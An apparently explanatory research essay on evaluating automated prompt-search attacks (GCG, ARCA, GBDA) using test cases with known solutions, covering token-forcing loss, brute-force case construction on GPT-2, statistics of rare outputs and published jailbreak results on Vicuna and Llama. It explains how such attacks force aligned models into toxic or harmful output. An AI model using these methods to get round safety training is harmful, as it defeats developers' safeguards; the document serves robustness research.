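# Building prompt-search test cases that are known to have a solution

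## What a failed prompt search does and does not show

A prompt search is an automated search for input text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Security researchers use it to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to write something its developers trained it to refuse. Auditors use it to look for secret triggers that someone trained into a model, or to reconstruct the prompt behind an output that a user complained about. When a search succeeds, anyone can confirm the result by running the model on the input. When it fails, either no such input exists or the search missed it.

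A test case with a known solution rules out the possibility that no input produces the target output. Someone finds or constructs an input that produces the output, checks it by running the model, and then runs the search on the same problem without giving it the answer. If the search finds nothing, it has missed a solution that exists.

### Tokens, greedy decoding and the target

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one.

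To generate text, a program picks a next token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chatbots usually pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so each input has one output, its greedy continuation, and whether an input "works" has a definite answer.

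The target is the output that the search must make the model produce, and it is often only a few tokens long. The attacker rarely controls the whole input, because a chat application puts earlier messages before the user's text and a marker for the start of the reply after it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, write the full input as P_pre‖X‖P_post, where ‖ means "followed by" and the attacker controls only X. P_post makes the search harder because the attacker doesn't control the tokens right before the model's output.

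### The token-forcing loss

Almost every input fails to produce a given target, so a plain yes or no gives a search nothing to go on. A discrete attack, meaning an algorithm that searches over token sequences, needs a measure of which of two failing inputs comes closer. Most use the token-forcing loss, as *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, calls it. Write s for the attacker's tokens, A and B for the fixed text before and after them, and t₁ … tₙ for the target. Then

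L(s) = − [ log p(t₁ | A‖s‖B) + log p(t₂ | A‖s‖B‖t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | A‖s‖B‖t₁…tₙ₋₁) ]

where p(t | x) is the model's probability for the token t straight after the text x. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so L(s) is the negative log-probability of the whole target. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce it.

*Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the target output for GPT-2 is "Your face is ugly". After a direct request for an insult, the target's probability rounds to zero. The input "Your face is pretty." raises it to about 0.0000057 (a loss of 12.1), and a jumble of unrelated words and symbols produced by the paper's search algorithm raises it to 0.391 (a loss of 0.94). Someone testing the model by hand would probably not have tried the jumble.

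The loss is only a proxy for success under greedy decoding. If it falls below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the whole target has a probability above one half, so every token in it must be the most likely one at its position and greedy decoding will produce the target. Above that value, the loss doesn't determine whether greedy decoding produces the target. For example, if each token in a ten-token target is the most likely one at its position, with probability 0.4, the loss is about 9.2 and greedy decoding still produces the target. An attack can therefore succeed at a high loss, or reduce the loss a lot and still fail because one token is only the second most likely at its position.

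### Why gradient descent does not apply directly

If the input were a picture, the loss would be nearly enough to guide the search. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use the gradient to find which small change lowers the loss, make that change, and repeat. Carlini and colleagues did this to models that accept both images and text, and forced toxic output from every model they tried.

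A prompt can't be changed by less than a whole token. The model represents each input token as a list of 50,257 numbers, with a one in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it gives something like 0.97 of one token and 0.03 of another, which doesn't correspond to any text. Rounding to the nearest real token usually gives back the original token. Switching to a different token is a large change, and the gradient is reliable only for small ones.

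Discrete attacks work around this in two ways. Some, such as GBDA (2021), optimise blends of tokens and then convert the result to real tokens. Others use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. The best known of these is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements at every position, runs the model on a random selection of these swaps to get their true loss, and keeps the best one. This works far better than ignoring the gradient, but it is not guaranteed to find a solution. Because GCG changes one token at a time, it can stall at a prompt that no single swap improves, even where changing two tokens together would solve the problem.

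Trying every input would come with a guarantee. For ten GPT-2 tokens, however, there are 50,257^10 possible inputs, or about 10^47.

### Two explanations for the same failure

Carlini and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they attacked Vicuna, a chat model whose fine-tuning was meant to prevent toxic replies. Given thirty tokens, neither GBDA nor ARCA, another shortlisting attack, made Vicuna produce the toxic target in more than 8% of attempts. The researchers reasoned that either aligned models such as Vicuna are robust to this kind of input, or the attacks were too weak to tell.

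A failed search may mean that no working input exists or that the search missed one, and neither can be ruled out in advance. Under greedy decoding, each input yields one output. If the attacker controls five tokens and the target has ten, there are 50,257^5 inputs for 50,257^10 possible targets, so at most one target in about 3 × 10^23 is reachable. A single token can also be unreachable because of the model's last layer, which computes each token's logit from a weight vector belonging to that token. Some arrangements of these vectors leave a token that can never have the highest logit, whatever the input. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test for such tokens and ran it on 150 public models. They found them in 13, all translation models, and in none of the seven language models, so the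 problem is probably rare. The test covers only the last layer, so a token that passes may still not be the top choice for any actual prompt.

The image attacks suggested that text attacks on Vicuna might exist too, since one of the models broken with images contained Vicuna. But an image can put the language model into states that perhaps no text can reach, and Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that equally effective text exists. A better attack, GCG, gave stronger evidence. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna produce 100 specific harmful strings word for word. GBDA succeeded on none of them and GCG on 88, so for at least 88 of the strings, a working input existed that GBDA had missed.

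That is an unsatisfactory way to find out, because it means waiting for someone to invent a stronger attack. Until then, a defence can look good merely because the attacks used to test it were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes this criticism of defences tested only against fixed attacks or attacks with little computing power.

### What a test case consists of

A test case has five parts:

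- a model f, where f(x) is the greedy continuation of x;
- fixed text A and B before and after the attacker's tokens, either of which may be empty;
- a set S of allowed inputs, for instance all sequences of ten tokens;
- a target t, with the success condition that f(A‖s‖B) begins with t;
- a known solution s* in S, which the builder has run through the model and found to meet that condition.

An attack receives everything except s* and passes if it returns any member of S that meets the success condition. If it returns s* itself, token for token, the result is an exact recovery. If it returns a different input that works, the result is an alternative solution. Some researchers require exact recovery because they want to know what a user typed. An alternative solution is just as good for judging whether an attack can find working inputs.

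These tests judge success by comparing strings, an advantage over tests that involve harmful content, where people disagree about what counts. The automatic check in the Vicuna experiments looked for toxic words, so it also accepted a reply that swore at the user and then claimed to be joking.

When an attack fails on a test case, a working input still exists, because s* is in S and the builder has seen it work. A search through all of S would have found it. The failure shows only that the attack was not good enough with the computation it was given. Carlini and colleagues write that "any failure thus indicates a flawed attack", where "flawed" has to include programming errors, unsuitable methods and sound methods stopped too early. A score on such tests therefore means little without the computing budget. *Claudini*, for example, gives every attack the same budget of 10^17 arithmetic operations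 per run on its random targets, and an attack that fails with that budget might pass with ten times as much.

The argument also depends on the attack and the known solution sharing the same S. If the builder's solution is fifteen tokens long and the attack may use only ten, there is no longer a guarantee that the attack has a solution to find.

### From test cases back to the open question

An auditor usually cares about an output for which nobody knows a solution. Suppose the attack solves a share r of comparable test cases that have solutions. If a solution exists for the auditor's output, the attack fails with probability 1 − r, and if none exists, it always fails. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that a solution exists by 1 − r.

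ARCA solved 11.1% of the 2023 brute-force tests when it had the same number of tokens as the known solution. If it finds existing solutions at that rate, someone who thought a solution was 50% likely to exist should lower that estimate only to 47% after a failed run.

A failed search is stronger evidence when the search method usually succeeds. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) present SODA, a search method that tries to recover the exact prompt behind an output, ideally from the logits as well as the text. They acknowledge that a failed search is ambiguous, because the input may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. But their tests indicate that SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 iterations. They conclude that if SODA finds nothing in that time, we can be 90% confident that any input behind the output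 is not four tokens long.

This is about right for an auditor who starts from even odds, since the failed run lowers the chance of a four-token input from 50% to 9%. It is too strong for one who had good reason to expect such an input. If the auditor started at 90%, the same run would lower the chance only to 47%. The recovery rate also has to come from cases like the one at hand, because SODA's rates vary widely. Over inputs of one to ten tokens, with logits available, it recovered 79.5% of random inputs and 95.7% of those written in the style of the model's training data. With only the output text, it recovered 3.6% of random inputs.

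### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem earlier. Their attacks make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and they judge a proposed defence by whether it stops these attacks. When Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), other researchers were quickly overturning most claims that a defence worked. Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing cannot replace an attack, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Evaluators therefore have to attack the system, and a claim of robustness is only as good as the attack used to test it. They warn that an attack very often fails only because of a correctable error in how somebody applied it.

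They advise anyone who introduces a new attack to check first that it succeeds on models already known to be insecure or on intentionally broken ones, because, they say, it is easy to design an attack that will never work on any model. They list this among the pitfalls that affect a smaller fraction of evaluations, so they did not treat it as a universal requirement. Another of their checks has a known solution built in. If the evaluator removes all limits on how far the picture may change, every attack should reach 100% success, since it could in principle swap in a picture of something else. A prompt search with a fixed number of tokens has no built-in solution, so the builder has to supply one.

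Testing an attack on a broken model can show that the attack works on something, but that model may be much easier to attack than the one in question. Carlini and colleagues instead ran their 2023 tests on an unmodified GPT-2. They followed a framework from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), whose test for image classifiers could have exposed weak evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences.

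Builders have used four methods to construct these test cases for language models. The first is to run the model by brute force on a very large number of inputs and choose as the target an output that only a few of them produce. The second is to draw a prompt and take its greedy continuation as the target, so the prompt is a known solution. The third is to fine-tune the model until a trigger string they chose produces a chosen output. The fourth is to pick random tokens as the target and allow enough input tokens for an instruction to repeat them, though someone still has to run that instruction to be sure it works.

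## Finding solutions by brute force

Someone who can run a model enough times doesn't need a clever search to build a test case. If they record the output for every input they try, any recorded output can serve as the target. Carlini and colleagues made their 2023 test cases this way and credit the method to a paper on image classifiers from earlier that year.

### The method's origin in work on images

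Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences for image classifiers should avoid randomness. Some defences add random noise to a picture before classifying it. An attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly until the noise causes a mistake. If the classifier gets a picture right with probability p, it gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time gets all of a hundred submissions right only 37% of the time.

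Randomness also makes a defence harder to test, because the same picture can fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. A deterministic classifier always gives a picture the same label, so an evaluator can look for weaknesses by classifying many pictures. Lucas and colleagues did this with a procedure they call Subspace Grid-sweep. The small colour pictures in their experiments consist of 3,072 numbers each, which is too many to try every slightly altered version. They picked between one and six directions in which to alter a picture, laid an evenly spaced grid along them, and classified every grid point within a set distance of the original. With six directions and nine values along each, that is up to 9^6 = 531,441 pictures. A grid can miss weaknesses between its points, so they also classified an equal number of random points from the same region. They then ran projected gradient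 descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient, within that region.

PGD with ten restarts fooled an undefended classifier on every picture for which any of the searches had succeeded. Against k-Winners-Take-All, a published defence, PGD with twenty restarts still did as well as the grid with one or two directions. With six directions, it found only 83% of the vulnerable pictures, while the grid found all of them. The defence had left in place inputs that fool the classifier, but had made the gradient less useful for finding them.

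Carlini and colleagues applied this method to text, using greedy decoding to make the model deterministic. They first search by brute force, then run the attack on the same space. They need no grid because tokens are already discrete.

### Working backwards from outputs

Carlini and colleagues decided against building test cases by choosing a target, such as a swear word, and then searching for an input that produces it, because such an input might be very hard to find, even by brute force. Suppose that one random input in ten billion makes the model produce the chosen word. A million random inputs will almost certainly contain no solution, so the builder still won't know whether the test case has one. Wu and Hilton (2024) make the same point about measuring rare outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If the true rate is far below 1/n, then n random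 samples will nearly always contain no examples of the output, whether the rate is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

They therefore gave up the requirement that the target be toxic and took whatever rare outputs the model happened to produce. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a piece of fixed text B from a dataset, in this case Wikipedia.
2. Put every possible sequence s of N tokens in front of it and run the model on s‖B. If there are too many sequences, use 1,000,000 random ones.
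3. Record the next token that the model produces for each s.
4. Keep B if the recorded tokens vary a little but not much.
5. Take the least likely recorded token as the target. The sequence that produced it is the known solution.

In the notation of a test case, A is empty and B is the Wikipedia text, so the Wikipedia text separates the attacker's text from the output.

The paper's example of a suitable B is the single word "Barack". GPT-2's next token is almost always "Obama", whatever text comes before "Barack". But if the whole input is "The first name [Barack", the model would probably close the bracket. The closing bracket is then the target, and the attacker has to find text that makes the model produce it after "Barack". "How are you doing?" is unsuitable because thousands of different tokens could follow it, depending on the context.

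The measure of variation in step 4 is entropy. If P(t) is the share of sequences for which the model produces the token t, the entropy in bits is

H = − Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that occurred. A text followed by a thousand equally common tokens has an entropy of about 10 bits. A text followed by "Obama" 999,999 times and by a bracket once has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits. If the next token never varies, the entropy is zero and there is nothing to aim for. Carlini and colleagues ask for an entropy that is "small-but-positive" and don't give a cut-off.

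Every recorded token has an input that produced it, however varied the other tokens are, so a solution exists with or without this filter. The filter selects texts that push the model strongly towards one answer, so that the attacker has to override that default.

The "Barack" example is easier to read than most real cases would be. "The first name [" is probably four tokens long, and there are about 6.4 × 10^18 four-token sequences, so the chance that a million random draws would include this one is roughly one in six trillion. Almost all the known solutions that random sampling finds are strings of unrelated tokens that happen to make the model predict an unusual next token.

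### Three settings and eight sets

Carlini and colleagues describe the difficulty of their cases with three numbers. They fix prevalence, the share of random allowed inputs that produce the target, at one in a million. The attacker controls 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. The number of target tokens also varies, but they don't list the values.

They made eight sets of cases from these settings and report only averages over the sets. Four input lengths combined with two target lengths would give eight, but that is a guess. Neither the main text nor the appendices list the sets or give the number of cases in each. Without those numbers, readers can't tell how precise the scores are. If an attack solves 10% of cases, the standard error is three percentage points with 100 cases and about one with 1,000. Separate scores for each set would also have shown whether the attacks did worse with two tokens or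 with twenty.

The paper describes the five steps above for a target of one token. They also work for longer targets if the builder lets the model generate a few tokens and records the whole string, which takes more computation for each input.

The prevalence of one in a million probably follows from the sample size. A token that appears once in 1,000,000 runs has a measured prevalence of 10^-6, the lowest possible for any token that appears. Two attacker tokens are also the fewest that allow an output this rare. With one token there are only 50,257 possible inputs, so any output that occurs has a prevalence of at least 1 in 50,257, or about 2 × 10^-5.

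### How long a random search takes

Two free tokens give 50,257² inputs, or about 2.5 billion. If one in a million works, about 2,500 of them are solutions. At the same rate, five tokens give about 3.2 × 10^23 inputs and 3.2 × 10^17 solutions, and twenty tokens give about 10^94 inputs and 10^88 solutions. A test case with a known solution therefore has a great many solutions, and the attack needs to find only one.

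The simplest possible attack is to try random inputs until one works. Write π for the prevalence. Each random input fails with probability 1 − π, so n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − π)^n, and the search succeeds with probability

P(success) = 1 − (1 − π)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−πn)

where the approximation holds for small π. For π = 10^-6 and a million tries, this is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Other numbers of tries give the following:

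| Random inputs tried | Chance of finding a solution |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 4,600,000 | 99% |

The number of attacker tokens doesn't appear in the formula. A random search takes as long on a twenty-token case as on a two-token case with the same prevalence of solutions, even though the search space is about 10^84 times larger. An attack that uses gradients may well behave differently, since a longer input gives it more positions to change, which is a good reason to vary the length while holding the prevalence fixed.

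Prevalence also limits how hard a case can be. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can work out an input from its output. Gradients would not help with such a model, but if one input in a million gave the desired output, blind guessing would still find one after a few million tries. Guessing could also solve all the 2023 cases if their prevalence is as stated, which makes it more striking that ARCA missed most of them.

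An attack that needs more than about five million runs of the model on such a case does no better than guessing. Wu and Hilton used the same reasoning in reverse when they limited their own experiments to 65,536 runs. They wanted to study methods that beat random sampling on rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5, so they chose a limit low enough that random sampling would almost never get a hit.

### Why brute force scores 100%

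Carlini and colleagues list brute force next to ARCA and GBDA in their results, with a pass rate of 100%. The rate is 100% because a text and target became a test case only if brute force had already found a solution. A fresh random search of a million inputs would solve about 63% of the same cases, assuming the stated prevalence is right. Reaching 100% would require trying every input, which is practical only with two tokens.

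Lucas and colleagues instead pooled the vulnerable pictures found by any of their methods and measured the share that each method found by itself. On the classifier with the k-Winners-Take-All defence, the grid averaged 95% and random sampling 88%, so brute force could lose to an attack, and it did in the tests with two directions. In the language-model tests, by contrast, a target that only ARCA could reach would never have become a test case.

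The 100% therefore isn't evidence that brute force is a better attack than ARCA. To compare the two, someone would have to run both from scratch, giving each the same number of model runs.

### What one hit in a million is worth

The builder can be sure that a solution exists, but much less sure of the target's prevalence. If the true prevalence is π and the builder runs M random inputs, the number of hits roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean Mπ. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use this to calculate the relative standard error of such measurements, which is about 1/√(Mπ). The error is 48% with about four expected hits, and the same formula gives 100% with one expected hit, as in the 2023 tests.

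A single hit in a million random inputs gives only a rough estimate of a token's true rate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 per million, because a rate of 0.025 would produce at least one hit in only 2.5% of such searches, and a rate of 5.6 would produce one hit or none in only 2.5%. A new search of a million random inputs would succeed 2.5% of the time at the lower rate and 99.6% of the time at the higher one.

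Choosing the target after seeing the counts adds a bias, because the interval assumes that the builder chose the token beforehand. Suppose that ten tokens could each follow a certain text with a true prevalence of one in ten million. A sample of a million has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. The builder would then record that token's prevalence as one in a million, ten times too high, and a fresh random search of the same size would solve the case only about 10% of the time.

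The error can also go the other way. Suppose instead that the text has five unusual next tokens, each with a true prevalence of three in a million. There is a 55% chance that at least one of them turns up exactly once. Choosing the rarest output then selects such a token, and its recorded prevalence is a third of its true prevalence.

Which error is more common depends on how many outputs of each kind a text has. The Good–Turing estimate gives an idea of this from the counts. If n₁ tokens turned up once and n₂ turned up twice in M runs, the tokens seen once have an average true rate of about 2n₂/(n₁M). With 30 tokens seen once and 10 seen twice in a million runs, that average is 0.67 per million. Language models can produce a great many tokens very rarely, so overestimates of prevalence are probably more common, which makes the cases harder than their labels indicate. Choosing texts with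 low entropy should limit the problem, because fewer rare tokens could be chosen as the target.

The fix is to choose the target with one sample and measure its prevalence with another, but a relative error of 10% takes about 100 expected hits, or 100 million fresh runs for each case. The alternative is to take only targets that turned up many times in a larger sample. Parulekar and Liu tested the effect of this while comparing two methods of estimating rare rates. On all targets, their own method was better or about equal under one error measure that treats over- and underestimates alike. When they dropped the targets with few hits, its advantage was no longer consistent, particularly on one of their three models. Noise from low hit counts can therefore change which of two methods looks better.

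### The price of brute force

In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and colleagues made their test cases with GPT-2 only, because the brute-force search takes so much computation. The builder has to run the model up to a million times to find out whether one candidate text is suitable, and then start again with the next. Carlini's slides for a talk on the same work, given under nearly the same title, include a chart of pass rates labelled GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna, but the paper reports results only for GPT-2.

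The restriction matters because the puzzle that prompted the tests was about Vicuna. GPT-2 is not a chat model and was not trained to refuse anything, so passing these tests shows only that an attack can steer a plain language model towards an unusual token. It is safer to infer that if an attack often misses existing solutions on GPT-2, its failures on a larger model with safety training give little reason to think that no solution exists.

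Wu and Hilton later used brute force on a much larger scale, but on smaller models. They ran 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight kinds of input on each of three models. The total of about 10^11 runs was feasible because the models have only one, two and four layers. The kinds of input include English words, Spanish words, hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Prevalence depends on the kind of input, since a token that is rare after random English words may be common after code. A one-in-a-million token gets about 4,300 hits in 2^32 runs, which reduces the relative error to 1.5%.

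Like Carlini and colleagues, they worked backwards from the outputs, but they picked 256 tokens at random from those with a measured rate between 10^-9 and 10^-5 instead of taking the rarest token. They wanted to test methods that estimate how often a token occurs. Because the model is known to produce each of these tokens, saving one working input for each would also give a set of test cases.

Two of the methods they tested search for working inputs, and one of these chooses its token swaps in a way adapted from GCG. With 65,536 runs of the model, both often found no working input for the rarest tokens and so estimated those tokens' rate as zero, although the brute-force count had shown that such inputs exist. Random guessing would not help either, because a token with a prevalence of 10^-9 would take about three billion tries for a 95% chance of success, compared with three million at the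 prevalence that Carlini and colleagues used.

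## How ARCA and GBDA did on the brute-force tests in 2023

Carlini and colleagues ran two published attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on their test cases. Both missed most of the solutions, partly because they were designed for somewhat different problems.

### GBDA: optimising a distribution over tokens

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) was introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021). Text is discrete, which rules out ordinary gradient descent, so GBDA searches for a probability distribution over texts. It keeps a table Θ with one row for each input position and one column for each vocabulary token, or about 500,000 entries for ten GPT-2 tokens. Softmax turns row i into probabilities, and the attack draws the token at position i from them, independently of the other positions. The entries are continuous, so gradient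 descent can adjust them to lower the average loss of the texts drawn from the table.

Drawing a token is a jump, however, and a gradient can't pass through it. During the search, Guo and colleagues therefore replace each drawn token with a blend of tokens. They add random noise g to every entry in the row and divide by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

weight of token j at position i = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

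At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and at a higher temperature it spreads over several. The model then takes as input the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for each token. This technique is called the Gumbel-softmax.

When the optimisation ends, Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 real texts from the table and run the model on each, stopping if one works. One draw may not be enough, because the attack minimised the loss on blends, and a blend can have a low loss even when the texts drawn from the same table don't work.

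Drawing each position independently can also combine tokens that don't work together. Suppose "New York" and "San Diego" both work as two-token inputs. A table that gives each city half the weight will produce "New Diego" or "San York" half of the time. The optimisation has to converge on one of the cities, which may take many steps.

Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to make text classifiers mislabel a passage after a few small edits. The search starts with a strong preference for the passage's original tokens and penalises edits that make the text less fluent or change its meaning. It lowered the accuracy of a GPT-2 news-topic classifier from 94.8% to 6.6%. But a topic classifier has only a handful of labels and any wrong one counts as a success, whereas a prompt search has to make the model output one particular token out of 50,257.

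### ARCA: one position at a time

ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) comes from Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They wanted to find surprising pairs of prompt and output, such as a harmless-looking prompt with a toxic completion, so ARCA can change the prompt and the output together. If the target is fixed, it changes only the prompt, as follows:

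1. Start with random tokens.
2. Choose a position i and leave the other tokens as they are.
3. Put 32 random tokens in that position, one after another, compute the gradient of the loss for each, and average the gradients.
4. Use the average to score every token in the vocabulary.
5. Run the model on the 32 best-scoring tokens and keep the one with the lowest true loss.
6. Go on to the next position. After the last, return to the first, and stop when the greedy continuation matches the target or after 50 sweeps through the prompt.

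Write e(v) for the embedding of token v, and s[i→v] for the prompt with v at position i. The score in step 4 is

score(v) = −(1/k) Σⱼ e(v) · ∇L(s[i→vⱼ])

where v₁ … v_k are the random tokens and ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. Each term comes from a straight-line approximation of the loss around vⱼ. A high score means that the approximation predicts a low loss for v. Scoring all 50,257 tokens this way takes one matrix multiplication, whereas computing their true losses would take 50,257 runs of the model.

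AutoPrompt, an attack from 2020, also works on one position at a time, but it uses a single gradient, taken at the token currently in that position. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging gradients, as ARCA does, makes the approximation less noisy and more accurate over the whole vocabulary. Their results fit this, since averaging is ARCA's only advantage over AutoPrompt when the target is fixed, and ARCA almost always did better.

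Jones and colleagues tested the attacks with 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens as target outputs, using prompts of two to eight tokens. No fixed text followed the prompt, so the attack controlled the tokens right before the output. Even so, every attack failed on most three-token targets, and GBDA solved fewer than 1% of them on GPT-2. They note that some failures may be inevitable because there may be no prompt that produces the target.

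To correct for this, they also computed a success rate over only the targets that at least one run of any attack had solved. On GPT-2 with three-token targets, ARCA averaged 58%, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. This gives a rough set of test cases with known solutions, but the solutions came from the attacks being tested. The calculation excludes any target that was too hard for all three attacks, which inflates their success rates. Brute force avoids this problem because it finds solutions independently of the attacks.

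### How GCG differs from ARCA

GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, also uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then checks their true loss. But ARCA selects the position to change before evaluating any candidates, while GCG considers all positions at once. In their experiments, Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 replacements for each of 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. They ran the model on 512 of these, chosen at random, and made the swap with the lowest loss, so the true losses determined both the new token and its position. Like AutoPrompt, GCG takes its gradient only at the current prompt and doesn't average over random tokens.

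Zou and colleagues compared how often GCG and AutoPrompt could make a chat model produce a harmful string word for word, giving each attack the same number of model runs per step. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded with 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt with 25%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded with 57% according to the paper's table (55% in its text) and AutoPrompt with 3%. The main difference between the two algorithms is how they choose which position to change, so this probably accounts for most of the gap. Zou and colleagues did not test ARCA, but they suggest that a version of it that considers all positions might improve on GCG.

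### The results that prompted the tests

Carlini and colleagues first tried ARCA and GBDA on chat-style inputs. They took harmless conversations from the Open Assistant dataset, cut each off after a random number of rounds, and chose a toxic target of one to three tokens from Jones and colleagues' list. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens, either before the user's question ("distant") or after it ("nearby"). Each prompt ended with a marker for the start of the reply. An attack succeeded if the toxic text appeared anywhere in the reply.

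| Model | ARCA, distant | GBDA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% ± 4% | 12% ± 3% | 84% ± 3% | 16% ± 3% |
| LLaMA | 2% ± 1% | 1% ± 1% | 61% ± 6% | 10% ± 1% |
| Vicuna | 6% ± 2% | 0% ± 1% | 8% ± 2% | 1% ± 1% |

Only Vicuna had training meant to prevent toxic replies. The nearby results suggest that this training worked, since ARCA succeeded in 61% of attempts on LLaMA, the model from which Vicuna was made, and in 8% on Vicuna. But in the distant tests ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna, even though LLaMA's developers had made no explicit attempt to align it. Something other than safety training must therefore explain why distant attacks rarely succeeded on LLaMA, and an obvious candidate is that ARCA is bad at this kind of search. If so, its 6% success rate on Vicuna is weak evidence of how well Vicuna resists distant attacks.

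Carlini and colleagues turned to the brute-force tests to find out whether the attacks were too weak.

### The scores

The attacks ran on each test case with the same number of free tokens as the known solution, and then with two, five and ten times as many.

| Free tokens, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
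| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA failed to solve nearly 90% of the test cases at the original length and more than two-thirds with ten times as many tokens. GBDA did worse throughout, as it had in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

The extra tokens make the test easier by giving the attacker more influence over the output, but they also weaken the guarantee that a solution exists. A ten-token sequence known to work may stop working if the attack has to put ninety other tokens around it. Solutions of the longer length almost certainly exist too, given how many there are at the original length, though Carlini and colleagues don't report checking this. The scores at the original length are therefore the best measure of how often the attacks miss a solution.

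### Why the attacks may have failed

Carlini and colleagues say their tests don't show that the attacks are incorrect, since the attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for. They attribute the failures to the harder task of having to "control the output at a distance". In the brute-force tests, a piece of Wikipedia text separates the attacker's tokens from the output, whereas in Jones and colleagues' experiments the attacker's last token comes right before the output. An attacker who controls the end of the input can finish with words that lead naturally to the target.

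Distance mattered much less on GPT-2, the only model used in the brute-force tests, than on LLaMA. Moving ARCA's tokens from after the question to before it lowered its success rate from 84% to 67% on GPT-2 and from 61% to 2% on LLaMA. ARCA could change 30 tokens in that experiment, more than in any brute-force case at its original length. But prompt length doesn't explain the difference either, because ARCA still reached only 30.6% when it had 20 to 200 tokens.

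The choice of targets probably explains more. A reply to a user can begin in many ways, so no single alternative to a toxic word is overwhelmingly likely. Carlini and colleagues also accepted the toxic word anywhere in the reply. In the brute-force tests, the target is a rare exception to the token that GPT-2 almost always produces, so the usual token may remain the most likely even after a large drop in the loss. The published scores don't separate the effects of distance and rarity, but a new test could do so by placing the same Wikipedia text before the attacker's tokens instead of after them, or by using more common targets.

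Working on one position at a time also makes the search harder, particularly for short prompts. With two free tokens, there is only about one solution for every 20 choices of the first token, so for most first tokens, no second token works. ARCA would then have to change the first token before it could find a solution, and the only sign of a better one is a lower loss.

Longer prompts ought to be easier in this respect. A 20-token prompt has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token. If one in a million prompts is a solution, a random prompt has on average one solution among its neighbours. In practice, solutions probably cluster, so some prompts have many nearby and others have none. Still, ARCA's search should often come within one token swap of a solution. With Jones and colleagues' settings, ARCA then checks only the 32 tokens that the gradient ranks highest, out of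 50,257 at the right position, and misses the solution if the token it needs isn't among them. This suggests that poor rankings caused many of the failures, but nobody appears to have measured how often a working token is among those 32.

### An unknown amount of computation

An attack can also fail because it didn't run long enough. Carlini and colleagues don't state how many iterations, candidates or restarts they gave ARCA and GBDA, or how long the attacks ran. The nearest guide is the settings Jones and colleagues used in their experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-J, a larger open model. They gave ARCA 32 gradients and 32 candidates, the most they could reliably fit in GPU memory. ARCA took about 2 to 12 seconds on average to find a solution, depending on the target's length, and never ran for more than a minute.

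The table compares these settings with those that Zou and colleagues used for GCG. It counts each gradient computation as one run of the model, although a gradient takes more compute than a plain run.

| Attack | Settings | Model runs for a 20-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA (Jones and colleagues) | 200 steps, 8 copies in parallel | 1,600 |
| ARCA (Jones and colleagues) | 50 sweeps, 64 runs per position | 64,000 |
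| GCG (Zou and colleagues) | 500 steps, 512 candidates per step | about 256,000 |

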